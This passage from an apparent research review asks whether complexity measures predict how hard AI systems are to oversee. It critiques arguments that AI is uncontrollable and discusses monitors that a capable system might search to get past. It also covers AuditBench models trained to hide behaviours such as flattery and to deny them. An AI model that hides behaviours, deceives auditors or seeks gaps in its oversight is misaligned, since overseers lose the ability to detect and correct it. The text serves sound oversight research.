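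The point about attackers is much better. A monitor failure rate of one input in a million is reassuring if inputs arrive at random, but it means very little if a capable system is searching for an input that works. Step 5 then becomes a claim that an advanced system would look for gaps in its oversight, that it would find one, and that people couldn't recover afterwards. The argument survives with this premise, but it depends mainly on the system's goals and the capability gap, and only a little on the theorems. Anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of those three claims.

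Yampolskiy also answers the standard objection to using Rice's theorem, that developers can choose to build a system they can verify. He compares about 100 people at a safety workshop with more than 10,000 at the machine-learning conference that hosted it. He estimates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as others, there is a 91 per cent chance that the first general AI will be an "arbitrary" one that nobody designed for safety.

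Workshop attendance is weak evidence about who will build a system. The word "arbitrary" also changes meaning. In Rice's theorem, it means that a procedure must work on every possible program, while in Yampolskiy's estimate it means that the developers paid too little attention to safety. A carelessly built system is still one particular program, so the argument also needs the premise that such systems are too hard to verify in practice. That seems likely, but it depends on engineering rather than on Rice's theorem.

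Finally, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, since nobody has proved that it is. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to build something dangerous, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. He also limits his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. His argument is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to oversee the agents companies use now.

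### The control paradox

The argument that oversight defeats itself appears in *Human-controllable AI* as the "control paradox". The more people use technology to strengthen their control over AI, the chapter argues, "the more complex the system may become", and the result is "a weakening of control ability". An engineering maxim that Yampolskiy quotes makes a similar point: "The more components there are, the more the things that can fail." As a series of steps:

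1. Overseers add tools to strengthen their control of a system.
2. Each tool adds components.
3. A system with more components is more complex.
4. A more complex system is harder to control.
5. So adding tools weakens control.

The argument uses "complexity" to mean the number of components at step 3, but whatever makes a system hard to control at step 4. Whether an extra component helps or hurts depends on how it is connected. If a machine fails when any of its parts fails, each extra part makes a failure more likely. A second monitor with different blind spots is also an extra component, but it can catch faults that the first one misses.

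The missing premise, which an evaluator can test, is that the new tool causes more errors than it prevents. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 faults out of 100, and a developer adds a monitor that catches 80 per cent of whatever the reviewer misses. If the reviewer works as carefully as before, only two faults get through. But if the reviewer starts to rely on the monitor and misses 60, then 12 get through, which is worse than without the tool. In this example, the tool makes oversight worse only if the reviewer misses more than 50 faults. With this premise, the argument holds for some tools and some reviewers, but not in general.

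*Human-controllable AI* describes the paradox on three levels, only one of which is about added tools. The concern at that level is that the programs people use to explain a black box may become black boxes themselves. That can happen, but people can test an explanation tool on a small network they already understand.

Another level concerns connected systems, where decisions in one part of a network can weaken a person's control over another. The third concerns speed. In the chapter's example, an online shop's pricing system updates its strategy every hour and its managers review it once a day, so they may face 24 changes at each review. Both difficulties would exist even without oversight tools. A tool might even solve the pricing problem, since a fixed limit on how far prices can move would work without anyone having to keep up.

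The chapter's own cases also count against a general law. In one, an AI system for diagnosing eye disease in Britain's National Health Service sorts scans into clearly normal, clearly abnormal and uncertain. Nurses quickly review the normal ones. Eye specialists examine the rest and must explain in writing why they accept or reject the system's advice. These steps add people, rules and paperwork. According to the chapter, misdiagnoses fell by 28 per cent compared with purely manual diagnosis, and the average wait fell from three weeks to two days. The chapter doesn't explain how the comparison was made, so the figures are weak evidence, but they point in the opposite direction from the paradox.

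The chapter recommends more technology as a remedy. One proposal is a car interface that, in an emergency, reduces the controls to essentials such as braking and steering. This would add software to the car but give the driver fewer things to deal with.

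## How to test whether a measure predicts oversight difficulty

Suppose an evaluator computes a complexity measure for twenty language models released over three years and finds that reviewers miss more faults in the models with higher values. The newer models are probably larger, more capable and trained for longer. Their learning coefficients may well be higher too, since estimates of the coefficient rose during training in the Pythia experiments. Almost any quantity that grew over those three years would have given the same result.

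Researchers faced the same problem when they looked for a measure that predicts how well a network generalises to new data. Their attempts are the closest precedent for testing whether a measure predicts oversight difficulty.

### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared how well more than 40 complexity measures predict a network's generalisation gap, the difference between its error on new images and its error on the training images. The study covered over 10,000 image-recognition networks. For the main comparison, the researchers varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three possible values each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations.

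They stopped training each network at about the same loss, because differences in loss could otherwise have predicted the gap by themselves. The small differences that remained still correlated weakly with the gap.

To score a measure, they checked for every pair of networks whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance, and −1 for a reversed one. They also calculated a second score, Ψ, by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting and averaging the results over the seven settings.

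They explained the need for Ψ with an imaginary measure that knows how deep a network is and otherwise guesses.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Ψ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, plus guessing | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| A sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The path norm combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. Its τ is almost the same as the imaginary measure's, but its Ψ is nearly three times as high, so an ordinary correlation would not have separated a promising measure from one that only tracks depth. The sharpness measure, which is related to curvature, depends on how small a change to the weights can spoil the network's answers. Parameter count did worse than guessing because the deeper networks usually had smaller gaps.

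### What later studies found

A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that good averages had hidden serious failures. The researchers evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, grouped by the exact change between the two, for example from two layers to three with everything else the same. They trained each version ten times. For every measure, they found at least one such change whose effect it always predicted in the wrong direction.

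Average error doesn't show whether a measure's mistakes are concentrated in particular cases. A measure that is always right about 90 changes and always wrong about another ten has the same average error as one that is wrong a tenth of the time about each of the 100. An overseer who relies on the first measure for a single system may have one of the ten bad cases, and repeating the calculation won't correct the error.

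Dziugaite and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths remained.

Pooling different kinds of network can also reverse the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to predict, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) examines about 150 networks from a public contest. In one of the contest's two tasks, a measure of the scale of the weights was lower for better networks in the pooled data, as theory predicts, but this trend disappeared or reversed among networks of equal depth. A measure based on the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues worked at each depth but failed on the pooled data.

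The networks in these studies were small image classifiers, and the rankings of particular measures are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has made a universal measure look harder to find. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) considers networks with far more weights than they need to fit their data. It proves that no guarantee based only on the training data and the finished network can be close to the true error for every learning method and every source of data. A measure could still rank networks correctly without giving a guarantee.

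Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes to training can greatly change a measure while barely affecting the network's performance. With one training algorithm, the path norm of an image classifier started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another algorithm, it was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. Reducing the learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000. The path norm also kept changing after the network had classified every training image correctly.

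A second measure was steadier but gave nearly identical values for three image sets that clearly differed in difficulty. The measure that tracked difficulty best uses the probability that random weights in a given network design fit the training data. It ignores the trained weights, so it would give the same value to two networks with the same design and data, even if only one had learned something dangerous.

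### A test for oversight

A test of oversight can include the same precautions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a higher learning coefficient makes a model's code harder to check.

1. **Choose one job and one outcome.** The job here is checking, and the outcome is the number of planted faults, out of 40, that a reviewer misses in two hours. A score that combined several jobs could hide a measure that works for one of them and fails for another.
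2. **Build pairs of models that differ in the measure but match in capability.** The tester trains many versions of one network design with different learning rates and batch sizes, which gave Lau and colleagues networks with similar training loss but different learning coefficients. The tester then keeps pairs whose scores on general tests are within a point of each other.
3. **Fix the overseer, the tools and the hours.** Each reviewer sees code from both models in a pair, in random order, and doesn't know which has the higher learning coefficient. The tester plants the same kinds of fault in both.
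4. **Write down the predictions before the reviews begin.** For each pair, the tester predicts that reviewers will miss more faults in the model with the higher value. With ten pairs, a useless measure has about a 1 per cent chance of being right at least nine times. If the tester tries eight unrelated measures, the chance that at least one of them passes by luck is about 8 per cent, so any winner needs a second test on new pairs.
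5. **Compare the measure with capability alone.** This requires further models that differ in capability. The tester predicts missed faults from a general capability score, then adds the measure and sees whether predictions improve for models not used to fit the formula.
6. **Repeat with other architectures.** The tester reports the worst result as well as the average.

The fifth step matters because capability is a strong competing explanation. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that around half of AI safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability and training compute. Benchmarks for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves, were among those that correlated highly with capability.

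If three reviewers spend two hours on each of 20 models, reviewing takes a fairly modest 120 hours for each architecture. Training enough versions to find ten matched pairs would take far more resources, so the first tests would probably have to use small models.

### Eight invented models

The numbers in this example are invented. Four models have a capability score of 50 and four have 70. Reviewers check code from each model, with 40 planted faults.

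| Model | Capability | Complexity measure | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 110 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 120 | 7 |
| C | 50 | 130 | 4 |
| D | 50 | 140 | 6 |
| E | 70 | 210 | 15 |
| F | 70 | 220 | 17 |
| G | 70 | 230 | 14 |
| H | 70 | 240 | 16 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between the measure and the number of missed faults is 0.95. Plotted, this would look like strong evidence that complexity makes code hard to check.

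Within each band, the correlation is exactly zero. The measure ranks three of the six pairs among models A to D correctly and three incorrectly, and the same is true of E to H. It ranks all 16 pairs that take one model from each band correctly, but so does the capability score.

Capability alone also gives better forecasts than the measure. Predicting the average for each capability band, 5.5 or 15.5 missed faults, gives an average squared error of 1.25, compared with about 2.4 for the best straight line based on the measure. Adding the measure to the capability score doesn't reduce the error below 1.25.

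Complexity could still make a system harder to oversee even if it predicts nothing further once capability is known. A larger network might be more capable because of its size, and the code it writes might be harder to check because the network is more capable. Size would then be a real cause of the difficulty, but comparing models of equal capability would hide its effect. Knowing the size would not help an overseer who already has the capability score, but it could still be a useful warning for a developer who is deciding how large a model to train and has no score yet.

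Four models per band are also too few to rule out a modest effect, so in a real study a correlation of zero would be a reason to test more models.

### Audits with a known answer

Some outcome data already exist. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There is one version for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour (example conversations, or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

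The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each audit it could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The auditor and its budget stayed the same throughout, so the success rate is a usable measure of oversight difficulty.

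The auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest of the four training combinations and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, averaged over the tools. Parameter count can't explain this difference, because all 56 models have the same base network and updates of the same rank. The easiest models learned their behaviour from documents, while the hardest learned it from conversations. The two groups also differed in how they learned not to admit the behaviour.

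The models are public, so a tester could estimate the learning coefficient or effective dimensionality of each one. Every behaviour has four versions, which form four pairs whose members differ in only one training choice. That makes 56 pairs, enough to calculate something like Jiang and colleagues' Ψ.

If the tester used only one set of tools, chance would make many of these comparisons unreliable. When the true success rate is 50 per cent, the rate observed in 16 audits is typically off by about 12 points, so two equally difficult models could easily differ by 25 points or more. Averaging over all 13 sets of tools would reduce this problem but hide large differences between tools. In one training combination, the auditor found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 14 of 16 when it also had a tool that describes the model's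 internal signals in words.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Their main results also come from a single base model, which isn't enough to test whether a measure works across architectures.

### When planting a behaviour damages the model

Capability can distort audit data as well. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that training a model to have a planted behaviour can damage its other abilities. They re-examined 19 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model using the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's internal signals favour partway through its calculation. The tool recovered the planted behaviour better in models that scored higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU (rank correlation 0.76).

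The less capable of these models were harder to audit, the opposite of what one would expect from the capability gap. A tester who ignored this might wrongly attribute an effect of damage to some complexity measure.

The 19 models differ in behaviour and training method, either of which could affect both scores. A second comparison has better controls. Wang and colleagues took 80 models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car, and used a different method to train the same base model on each rule. The logit lens results tended to improve most where retraining had most improved the model's general ability. But the new training method could have affected the logit lens results and general ability separately.

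One survey of earlier work describes *AuditBench* as reporting only how often its models show the planted behaviour, but the current version also mentions checks for whether the models got worse at following instructions. Anyone using these models to test a complexity measure should still include each model's general ability in the baseline.

Wang and colleagues also describe a simple way to repair some of the damage, which is to mix the trained weights with the original ones:

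new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 1 the model keeps all of its new training, and with q = 0 it returns to the original. A tester could adjust q to match models on capability before an audit. The planted behaviour also gets weaker as q falls, so the tester would have to check that the matched models still show it equally often.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

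Studies of prompting offer a possible outcome to measure when the overseer's job is to correct the model. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for a few tokens that, placed before a short Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue the passage with a chosen token. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of target tokens if prompts of at most k tokens can reach at least a share 1 − ε of them.

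Prompts of up to ten tokens could make three models produce the passage's real next token at least 97 per cent of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probabilities, the search found a working prompt at least 85 per cent of the time. When targets were spread evenly from the most to the least likely token, it succeeded only 46 per cent of the time with Falcon-7b. These figures are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

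Controlling one token is very different from correcting an agent. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the results are also hard to compare between model families, because each family divides text into tokens differently. Llama's vocabulary had about 30,000 tokens and Falcon's about 65,000, so ten tokens can carry up to 149 bits in Llama and 160 in Falcon. An attacker can also use a short prompt or a small update to the weights to control a model, just as an overseer can.

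The later method from Cheng and colleagues, who measured control over the formality of a story, works with longer outputs and needs only prompts and replies. They prove how many conversations are enough to find every outcome that occurs with probability at least p. For N possible outcomes and a confidence of 1 − δ, the number is the larger of N and

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

If a tester divides formality into ten levels and sets both p and δ to 0.05, they need 104 conversations for one opening prompt. Finding outcomes that occur once in a million conversations would take about 5.3 million conversations, so the method is practical for measuring everyday steering but not for finding rare failures. The proof doesn't depend on the model's design, so a tester could compare models from different developers on the same task.

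### What an outsider can compute

A measure that passes the test may still be unavailable to the people who need it, because many of the most capable models are closed and outsiders can't inspect their weights.

| Candidate | Can an outsider compute it for a closed model? |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Effective dimensionality | No, because it requires the weights |
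| Intrinsic dimension | No, because it requires control over how training changes the weights |
| Learning coefficient | No, because it requires the weights |
| Description length | Only upper limits, from explanations that reproduce the replies |
| Environmental complexity | Partly, if the outsider runs the system and has its logs and permissions |
| Behavioural complexity | Yes, by running the same tasks many times |
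| Capability gap | Yes, if the system and the overseer take the same tests |

A tester can therefore compare all the candidate measures only on open-weight models. If the learning coefficient predicted oversight difficulty best, an outside overseer of a closed model would still need its developer to calculate the coefficient or give someone independent access to the weights.
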